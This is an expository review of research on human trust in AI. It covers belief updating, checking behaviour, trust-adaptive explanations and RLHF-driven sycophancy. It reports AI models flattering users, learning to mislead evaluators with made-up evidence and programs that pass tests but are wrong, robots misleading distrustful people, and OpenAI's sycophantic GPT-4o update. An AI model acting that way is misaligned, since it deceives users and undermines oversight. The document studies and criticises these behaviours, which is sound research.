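*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how closely people's learning matches Bayes' rule. Its 240 US participants each did ten rounds of three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant. The assistant's scripted answers were right 30% of the time when judging grammar, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Before each task, they said what their estimate would be after the AI gave one right answer and after it gave one wrong one. The researchers used these predictions to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief, and so how much each outcome should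 have changed it.

On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief three to four points higher, on average. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since an assistant's skill at one task is usually some evidence about its skill at another. But carry-over does explain how the programmer could come to trust the assistant too much with databases because it writes tests well. Before any experience, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation already had a belief about eight points higher, on average.

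*The Belief Update Gate*, a later paper by the same researchers, reanalysed the 7,200 rounds and found that learning averaged half speed because people often didn't update their beliefs, rather than because everyone adjusted a little too cautiously. The reported belief did not change in 67.3% of rounds, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%. The slope relating actual changes to Bayesian ones, where 1 means full updating, was 0.494 over all the rounds the researchers could classify, but 0.949 among rounds in which the report moved.

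The "gate" is the separation between whether a person's reported trust changes and how much it changes. Reported trust was more likely to change when the outcome was far from what the person expected. People whose reported trust never changed had seen outcomes at least as surprising as others had. They started about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and ended just as far away, while everyone else narrowed the gap to 21 points. Neither self-confidence nor knowledge of AI predicted whose reported trust would stay the same throughout a task.

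The figure of 0.949 does not show that people learn almost perfectly once something gets their attention, because someone who saves up several small changes and reports them together will seem to react strongly to the last outcome. Many of the changes missing from the reports would also have been tiny. If a person's belief of 70% carries the weight of ten past outcomes, one success should raise it by 2.7 percentage points, and few people may bother to move a slider for so small a change. The researchers accept that an unchanged report can hide a small change of mind.

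They distinguish three ways in which experience can fail to calibrate people, each of which calls for a different remedy:

- The belief does not move. More of the same feedback may achieve little, so they suggest testing running totals or prompts to reflect.
- The belief moves in the right direction, but too little.
- The belief moves, but behaviour does not. A programmer might come to doubt the assistant's database changes and still approve them because a deadline is close. Here the user needs help acting on the doubt.

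The data are mostly relevant to the first two, because the reanalysis did not model belief and behaviour together. The original analysis suggests that the third is plausible. Higher belief led to more delegation, but a ten-point increase in belief raised the odds of delegating by only 17% to 20%. Someone who delegated half the tasks would then delegate about 54%.

### Learning about errors by checking

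Participants in the drone experiment and in the experiments by Dietvorst and Biswas and their colleagues could learn whether an answer was right without looking for errors. The programmer usually learns this by checking, or months later when a customer complains. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee found that operators monitored untrusted automation more often. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate what can happen when trust reduces checking, and with it the evidence on which trust depends.

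Suppose each output is wrong with probability *e*. A user with trust *T* checks a share 1 − *T* of outputs, and a check always exposes an error. The user counts unchecked outputs as right unless an error surfaces later, which happens with probability *d*. (In the earlier formula for whether checking is worthwhile, *d* was the chance that a check exposes an error.) An error can therefore come to light through a check, with probability 1 − *T*, or by surfacing later, with probability *T* × *d*. The user counts as wrong a share of outputs equal to *e* × [(1 − *T*) + *Td*]. Trust stops changing, on average, when it equals the share that the user counts as right:

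*T* = 1 − *e* × [(1 − *T*) + *Td*]

Collecting the terms in *T* gives *T* × (1 − *e* + *ed*) = 1 − *e*, so trust settles at

*T*\* = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* + *ed*)

Guo and Yang's formula for long-run trust has the same form, with the ratio of the failure weight to the success weight in place of *d*. If only one in ten unchecked errors surfaces, trust settles at the same level as if the user saw every error but gave each one a tenth of the weight of a success.

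The table shows the results for a system that is wrong 20% of the time, so that calibrated trust would be 0.80.

| Chance that an unchecked error surfaces later | Trust settles at | Errors not caught before use, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 19.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 0, but the user always checks at least a quarter | 0.95 | 15 |

Calibrated trust and good checking are separate goals, as the last row shows. The user there checks 25% of outputs and so finds a quarter of the errors, or five per 100 outputs. Trust settles at 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95. This is less accurate than the trust of a user who eventually hears about every error, but fewer errors get through because that other user checks only 20% of outputs.

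Experience can first correct a user's excessive caution and then lead them to trust a system too much. Suppose a programmer starts with a trust of 0.60, learns at a rate of 0.1 and never hears about errors in outputs they don't check. Their average trust passes the correct level of 0.80 after nine outputs and reaches 0.99 after forty.

### What drives the result

The most important assumption is that users count an unchecked output as correct unless an error surfaces. If they learned only from outputs they had checked, trust would settle at 0.80 even if no unchecked error ever surfaced. If they also learned from unchecked errors that surfaced, and half of them did, trust would settle too low, at 0.67, because users would hear about unchecked failures but never about unchecked successes. Trust could also drift back to the initial belief, as Gao and Lee describe. Experiments that reveal every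 outcome cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The model also assumes that errors and successes weigh the same. If errors weigh more, with illustrative weights of 50 for an error and 20 for a success, trust settles at 0.62 when every error surfaces and at 0.92 when only one unchecked error in ten does. The same person, with the same dislike of errors, can therefore trust one system too little and another, equally reliable one too much. This may explain how algorithm aversion in the laboratory can coexist with complacency at work. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms more willingly when errors stay out of sight. If no unchecked error surfaces, trust still climbs to 1 with these weights. An error would have to count more than five times as much as a success to prevent this.

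The evidence on monitoring supports the assumption that users check less as their trust rises, but not that checking falls in exact proportion or ever reaches zero. A user who always checks some outputs avoids the worst case. The model also follows only one person, whereas in a large population other users' complaints can reveal errors. It assumes a fixed error rate, and a changing one makes matters worse. For example, if one in ten unchecked errors comes to light and a new release raises the error rate from 5% to 20%, trust falls only from 0.995 to 0.976.

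### Where explanations enter

An explanation can change how many outputs people check and how many errors their checks catch. Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong and the programmer always checks a quarter of the outputs, but checking now reveals only half the errors in them. Errors the programmer doesn't catch are never discovered. Trust settles at 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.975, and the programmer misses 17.5 errors per 100 outputs. If a note points to a decisive test, so that checks catch every error, trust falls to 0.95 and missed errors fall to 15. If a note only reassures the programmer, who then checks one output in ten, trust rises to 0.99 and missed errors rise to 19. A developer who chose between the two notes by asking users how much they trusted the assistant would pick the one that leads them to miss more errors.

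Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 15 people to correct the topic labels that software had given to an interview transcript, a task in which errors were hard to miss. Trust rose and then fell back among those who saw explanations, and declined among those who did not. The difference in overall trust was not statistically significant, and the paper follows only two people from each group in detail. The two with explanations lost trust when the labels seemed to get worse, while the two without them complained that they couldn't tell how the software was making its decisions.

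## Systems that adjust explanations to the user's trust

The coding assistant writes the same kind of note for a programmer who doubts every change as for one who has stopped reading the code. An adaptive system would give the first programmer more evidence and the second a reason to check the code. To do that, it needs a way to tell them apart and a rule for what to show each.

### A robot that estimates trust and workload

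An early and unusually explicit version comes from Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. They built a simulated robot that helped people search buildings for gunmen and varied how much it showed them. Each mission had 15 buildings, and each building had an even chance of containing gunmen. The robot surveyed a building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and the person then chose. The robot was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know the figure. Their choices cost them time:

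| Choice | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 seconds | 23 seconds (including 20 to recover from injury) |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

The robot had three levels of transparency. At the low level, it told people whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had picked up. The high level also added seven thermal images from inside the building, which people could judge for themselves.

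With these time losses, the right level of trust depends on which armour is recommended. Someone who follows a recommendation of light armour loses an average of 9 seconds (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), against 7 for ignoring it. Someone who follows a recommendation of heavy armour loses an average of 7 seconds, against 17 for ignoring it. A person who has only the recommendation to go on should therefore always wear heavy armour, and a good controller should encourage trust in recommendations of heavy armour and discourage trust in recommendations of light armour.

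The robot cannot observe trust or workload, so the model treats each as a hidden state that is either low or high. The robot does observe whether the person follows the recommendation and how long the decision takes. Akash and colleagues assumed that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only decision time. They also assumed that the next hidden state depends on the current one, the type of recommendation, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the level of transparency. Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process.

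Akash and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from data on 196 people, each of whom completed one mission at each level of transparency. In most situations, high transparency was the most likely to move someone from high trust to low, because the images let people catch the robot's mistakes. It was also the most likely to keep a person's workload high.

The robot updates its belief about the person's trust in two steps. It first predicts the chance *p* that trust is now high, given its previous belief and the latest display. It then corrects the prediction in light of the person's response, which is to agree or disagree:

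new belief = *p* × P(response | high trust) / [*p* × P(response | high trust) + (1 − *p*) × P(response | low trust)]

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that trust is high. Suppose also that the next display keeps high trust high 90% of the time and raises low trust 30% of the time (both figures are invented). Then *p*, the chance that trust is high after the display, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree 97.87% of the time, and people with low trust disagree 99.71% of the time. The estimate therefore rises to 99.8% if the person agrees and falls to 4% if they disagree. The robot updates its estimate of workload in the same way, using response times.

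To choose a display, the robot needs a measure of success. Akash and colleagues combined two costs, both in seconds:

reward = −[ζ × expected time lost through the armour decision + (1 − ζ) × expected response time]

The fitted model gives an average response time of about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload. The designer sets ζ, the weight on time lost to poor decisions relative to time spent thinking. A second of each counts equally when ζ is 0.5, but a second lost to a poor decision counts about ten times as much at 0.91 and 19 times as much at 0.95. The robot picks the display with the best expected reward over the current building and later ones, which count slightly less. With ζ at 0.5, it never showed the thermal images, because people took too long over them. With the higher weights, it showed them when it was nearly certain that the person's trust was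 high.

### A trade-off, and a doubtful measure of trust

Akash and colleagues tested the adaptive robot in two further studies, analyzing data from 100 people in the first and 97 in the second. The first study compared a fixed high-transparency display with adaptive displays at weights of 0.5 and 0.95. The second compared fixed medium-transparency and high-transparency displays with an adaptive display at a weight of 0.91.

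Fixed high transparency produced the best armour decisions but slow responses, while fixed low transparency produced faster responses but the worst decisions. The adaptive displays fell between these two on both measures, so none beat every fixed display on either. At a weight of 0.91, the adaptive display led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. A designer can therefore use the weight to trade speed against accuracy.

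A robot that showed the images at randomly chosen buildings, regardless of trust, would probably also have produced results between the extremes. Neither study tested such a robot, so the findings do not show that the trust estimates helped. Akash and colleagues also note that they fitted the model to missions with a fixed display, whereas the adaptive robot sometimes changed its display from one building to the next.

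It is also doubtful that the model's "high trust" is trust. People in that state agree with the robot almost every time, while people in the other state almost never do. In the example above, one agreement would still have raised the belief to 99% if the prediction had been 20% instead of 66%. The estimate is therefore close to a record of whether the person relied on the robot in their last decision. A forecast of whether someone will accept the next recommendation can still be valuable, but a designer cannot use it to tell whether the person trusts the system or is only rushing to meet a deadline.

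The reward also wrongly assumes that a person is equally likely to agree whether or not the robot is right about that building. The model can represent a person who becomes more sceptical after seeing the images, but not one who uses them to reject only the wrong recommendations. It may therefore undervalue the images, whose main benefit is to help people tell good advice from bad.

### Acting on the trust that people report

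*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) avoided having to infer users' trust by asking them to rate it. Participants worked through 30 problems with an AI's help. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Without the AI, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time in most conditions, but in one version of the science task it was overconfident and right 64% of the time.

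Reported trust predicted whether people then accepted the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what the AI showed at these extremes. When trust was below 5, it added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. The coding assistant could similarly point out that the new premium function passed every test but that no test covers customers over 80. The table shows the results for problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed and trust was at the relevant extreme. Each range covers the three combinations of task and AI, each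 with 20 to 30 people per condition.

| Trust | What the AI added | Error it was meant to reduce | Both reliance errors combined | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Supporting explanation | Underreliance fell 13–31% | Fell 9–38% | Rose 10–19% |
| High | Counter-explanation | Overreliance fell 10–23% | Fell 19–36% | Rose 8–20% |

Other groups saw the same explanations on every problem, regardless of their trust, and gained less. Always showing the doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate than showing them none. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust who always saw counter-explanations did worse than people who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations either lose faith in them after seeing many misleading ones or stop reading them closely. In a further experiment, the group that saw supporting explanations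 when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high did better overall than groups that saw only one kind.

This is better evidence for adaptation than the robot study provides, because adaptive explanations beat constant ones. But the adaptive groups also saw fewer explanations, so the benefit may have come from quantity rather than timing. A comparison group that saw equally few explanations at random moments would have separated the two. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before people could answer, which may account for part of their effect. Finally, the comparisons cover only moments of extreme trust. People in different groups reached those moments after different experiences, so random assignment does not fully rule out other differences between the groups.

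The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. When trust was low, underreliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and when trust was high, overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Accuracy during these periods of low or high trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Thirty people took part in each condition.

The experimental conditions would be hard to reproduce at work because participants learned the correct answer after every problem, which the programmer rarely does, and rated their trust 30 times. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction record, such as using the AI's recent accuracy or a statistical model of how each outcome changes trust. The best estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with participants' own ratings. None of the methods scored above 0.5 at identifying moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means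 no misses and no false alarms. These results cast further doubt on whether a system can infer trust from a few clicks.

The thresholds of 5 and 8 also do not depend on how good the AI is, so they cannot distinguish excessive trust from calibrated trust. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest intervening when trust departs from the system's actual reliability. That requires estimating the system's reliability on the task at hand as well as the user's trust.

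### Making people think before they accept

A system can also keep its explanation the same but prompt the user to think again before deciding. In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this by interrupting a doctor's quick judgement. Researchers call such interventions cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the scored questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

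In one design, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure.

When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing designs chose to remove the ingredient it wrongly suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw everything at once. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly.

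Overall performance did not improve. People picked the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that performance on the questions it got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people reject more of the AI's advice, whether good or bad. Some explanations have the opposite effect and make people accept more of both.

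People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user ratings would again be a poor guide for a developer. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, it raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance, though both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting which ingredient to remove.

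If forcing everyone to think prevents some correct decisions, it makes sense to do it only when trust is excessive. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in the science task by adding a ten-second pause after the AI's answer appeared, only when trust was above 8. The pause reduced reliance errors and raised accuracy. No group paused on every question, so the experiment cannot show that pausing only when trust was high worked better than pausing every time.

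They also tried delaying the AI's answer by ten seconds when trust was low. During the delay, people saw a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The delay had little effect. A wait before the advice mainly gives people time to form their own view, and in the science task they had already given an answer by then, so the result need not conflict with the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues used.

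### When more explanation does not lower trust

A counter-explanation gives the user a reason for doubt, whereas most explanations only add information, which can raise trust that is already too high. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that shows how a designer can run into this problem.

In one study, a chatbot helped 15 people with hiring, financial or legal tasks over 144 recorded steps. It kept two running scores between 0 and 1. The trust score estimated the user's trust from the answers they accepted and the ratings they gave. The trustworthiness score was based on the judgements of a hidden observer, who also planted errors in some answers. When the trust score exceeded the trustworthiness score by more than a set margin, the chatbot recorded over-trust and warned the user to verify the output. Its rules also called for an explanation in such cases.

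When users over-trusted the chatbot, explanations that added information without changing the substance of its answer narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in only one of four cases, and trust rose in three of the four. Corrections to the answer narrowed the gap in all six cases, although trust rose in three of them. This result came partly from the scoring rules, under which a correction counts as evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy. Showing only the warning had little effect, and trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where this happened.

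These counts are tiny, and the observer chose when to intervene, so Ding and colleagues make no causal claim. A designer can close a gap between trust and trustworthiness by lowering the user's trust or by improving the system. Correcting an answer improves the system, which is often better for the user, but it leaves the user's trust in the next answer as high as before. An explanation that only elaborates on the answer neither lowers trust nor improves the system.

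The chatbot's judgement of whether users trust it too little also depends heavily on the second estimate, its trustworthiness score, which Srinivasan and Thomason's thresholds leave out. The score started at 0.925, the language model's result on a test of general knowledge, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658. The system therefore recorded too little trust at the start of every session. But the test was a poor measure of how well the chatbot would handle a legal dispute, so there was no good reason to think that these users were too sceptical.

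### Steering and manipulation

A system that can lower excessive trust can also lower warranted trust or raise unwarranted trust, using the same model of the user for a different goal. The system's developer chooses that goal, and a company may gain more if users accept every output than if they accept only the correct ones. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, modelled a version of this problem. People tend to assume that a robot's actions are the best way to reach its goal, and a robot designed around this assumption can exploit it to pursue its objective more efficiently.

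In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a model to predict how people respond to an AI's advice and to explanations that show how much each factor counted. They then altered the explanations to push people towards chosen decisions. One set of alterations made people's decisions less fair to particular groups, and another made decisions more accurate in most of the tasks. People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones.

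The helpful version is in some ways more troubling. Li and Yin produced the altered explanations without access to the AI model, by searching for whatever would lead people to the target decision. The explanations therefore improved people's choices without describing how the AI had reached its answer. This could be acceptable to someone who objects to manipulation only when it does harm, but not to someone who thinks an explanation should be true.

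A system can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advised a person on protective gear, in a search much like the one Akash and colleagues used. The robot's only goal was to save time and prevent injury. In one version, it assumed that a distrustful person does the opposite of what it recommends. It then learned to give such people advice it expected to be wrong. This lowered their trust further and made them easier to steer, because someone who always does the opposite is predictable.

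Guo and colleagues respond to the objection by changing the robot's goal. They added a reward for gaining trust, largest early in the mission, and the robot mostly stopped misleading people. When simulated trust began at 0.67, this barely worsened the team's score, but when trust began at 0.33, the score was 6% to 8% worse. The robot still misled distrustful people near the end of a mission, when future trust mattered little. It never manipulated people if it assumed that those who distrusted it would ignore it and use their own judgement, which is probably the more common reaction.

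The robot earned the extra reward only when its recommendation matched the real threat, so it was in effect rewarded for being right. A reward for gaining trust by any means would lack this safeguard, because the robot might also earn it through flattery or empty reassurance.

Another reply is to accept that systems will influence trust and to limit how they do it. Even a fixed display influences trust. Srinivasan and Thomason say that designers should not misrepresent what the AI believes, and they encourage telling users that the system models their trust. Their own message that the AI was thinking is hard to defend by the first standard, though it was part of an experiment and did not work. A pause easily meets that standard because it adds no claim that could be false. Counter-explanations meet it if the reasons they give are real, but a system that shows reasons for doubt only to trusting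 users still controls what each person learns. Telling users about this would let them allow for it, but might also weaken the effect. None of the five experiments compared users who knew about the adjustment with users who did not.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) presents evidence that repeated misleading explanations gradually erode trust. This gives some support to the more optimistic view that manipulation eventually stops working because users notice it. But people in Li and Yin's experiments did not notice, and users who do lose trust may already have made many bad decisions.

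All these replies work best when someone can say what the right decision would have been. In the building search, for example, there is a correct choice of armour, so we can tell whether the system steers people towards it or away from it. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many real decisions offer no such standard. They imagine a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shortest, gets caught in a storm on a path without shelter, and is injured. The advice was reliable, but the hiker needed help with a different question. An AI can also change what a person wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice. For decisions like these, they would have the system help people work out their goals and options, including whether to ask an AI at all.

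## User approval and corrections as training signals

An adaptive display changes what the user sees but leaves the model behind it alone. Developers can also use people's reactions to change the model. If the programmer clicks a thumbs-up under one of the coding assistant's notes, the developer can train the next version on that click, or on the programmer's correction to the code. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer, while a correction also records what was wrong with it. (Approving an agent's individual actions, which settles what it may do next, is a separate matter.)

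### From ratings to a new model

Language models learn from approval mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in a cycle:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or rate single answers.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these ratings. This second model gives any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it.
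3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
4. Users rate the new model's answers and explanations, and the developer can use those ratings in the next round.

In the second step, developers often assume that people's choices depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people prefer A 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealised version of the third step, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales them to add up to 1. A higher β means stronger training pressure.

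Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this model to study sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Suppose also that all agreeing answers get the same score, as do all correcting answers. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β.

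| Training pressure (β) | Model agrees, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Model agrees, if raters prefer agreement 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7% at a pressure of 5, so firm knowledge of the facts gives some protection.

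Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others, so the same procedure can amplify an error or correct it, depending on what the raters rewarded.

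Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings this way. Developers often screen ratings by checking whether raters agree with one another, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check cannot remove a bias that shared working conditions produce across raters.

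Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derived the penalty mathematically but did not test it in training. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the raters' preference and hold agreement at 20%. However, the developer would need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

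### When people approve what they cannot check

Sycophancy is one way to win approval without being right, and a convincing argument for a wrong answer is another. Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers is right, and people approve a share *h* of the right answers and *f* of the wrong ones. Then

approval = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and users approve 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Overall approval is then 55%. Making the model ten percentage points more accurate raises overall approval by three points. Making its wrong answers more acceptable, so that users approve 50% of them, raises it by five. If users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, they approve both at the same rate, and greater accuracy does not raise approval.

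The standard early demonstration is Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

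35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged output the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which version they saw. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
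| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

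Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more plausible. Incorrect programs became harder to read, yet passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. A language model's own explanations helped students catch errors on the law school test, possibly because faulty reasoning has visible gaps. If so, training on approval could remove those gaps without correcting the errors.

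The models are old and had only about seven billion parameters, and a user with more than three minutes might do better. Later results are mixed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a simulated listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, fabricated claims on one test set rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against stubborn listeners also used false information more often than models trained against neutral ones, so an audience may encourage fabrication just by being hard to persuade. But the reward was for persuasion, which is a cruder signal than approval.

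*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that training a model to imitate persuasive text increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on preferences made no difference (−0.01). The experiment was not preregistered. It measured attitudes, whereas Wen and colleagues studied whether people can spot wrong answers, so the two results do not contradict each other. The experiment suggests that preference training does not necessarily make a model more persuasive.

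### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT, which it said 500 million people used each week. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. It first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary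 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable user results, a decision it later called wrong.

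The user test was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well on that test whether it has become more helpful or only more agreeable. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but it was not quantified.

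By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions included with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback contributed to the problem but also helped expose it, possibly because flattery is easier to recognise across many conversations than in a single answer.

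OpenAI published no figures on how much each change contributed, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. Its two accounts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs signal was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such clicks as an ordinary part of training and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes an additional reward signal introduced with this update. In a blog post of the same title, the software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected the clicks for years but seemed not to have used them in this way before. He thought the biggest mistake was letting the measurements overrule the testers.

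The release policy that OpenAI announced on 2 May 2025 addresses that mistake by allowing problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, to block a release even when user tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update.

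Its earlier promise to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction is a less convincing remedy. Waiting helps when users eventually discover that the advice was bad, as they usually do with a faulty program. But if ChatGPT assures someone that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault, that person may never find out otherwise and may stay satisfied for years.

### Why users reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved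 of it.

People who talked to the endorsing model for eight rounds rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or honest. In another experiment, people trusted the same advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their judgement just as much.

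These results show how training on approval can create a feedback loop. Flattery raises trust and ratings, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and the people who come back supply more of the later ratings. The experiments cover only the first of these steps, and they measured people's intention to return, not whether they did. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement only with disapproval, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the preference may therefore come from dislike of being told off, and a model that gently raised the other person's point of view might lose less approval.

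### Correcting a model through its explanation

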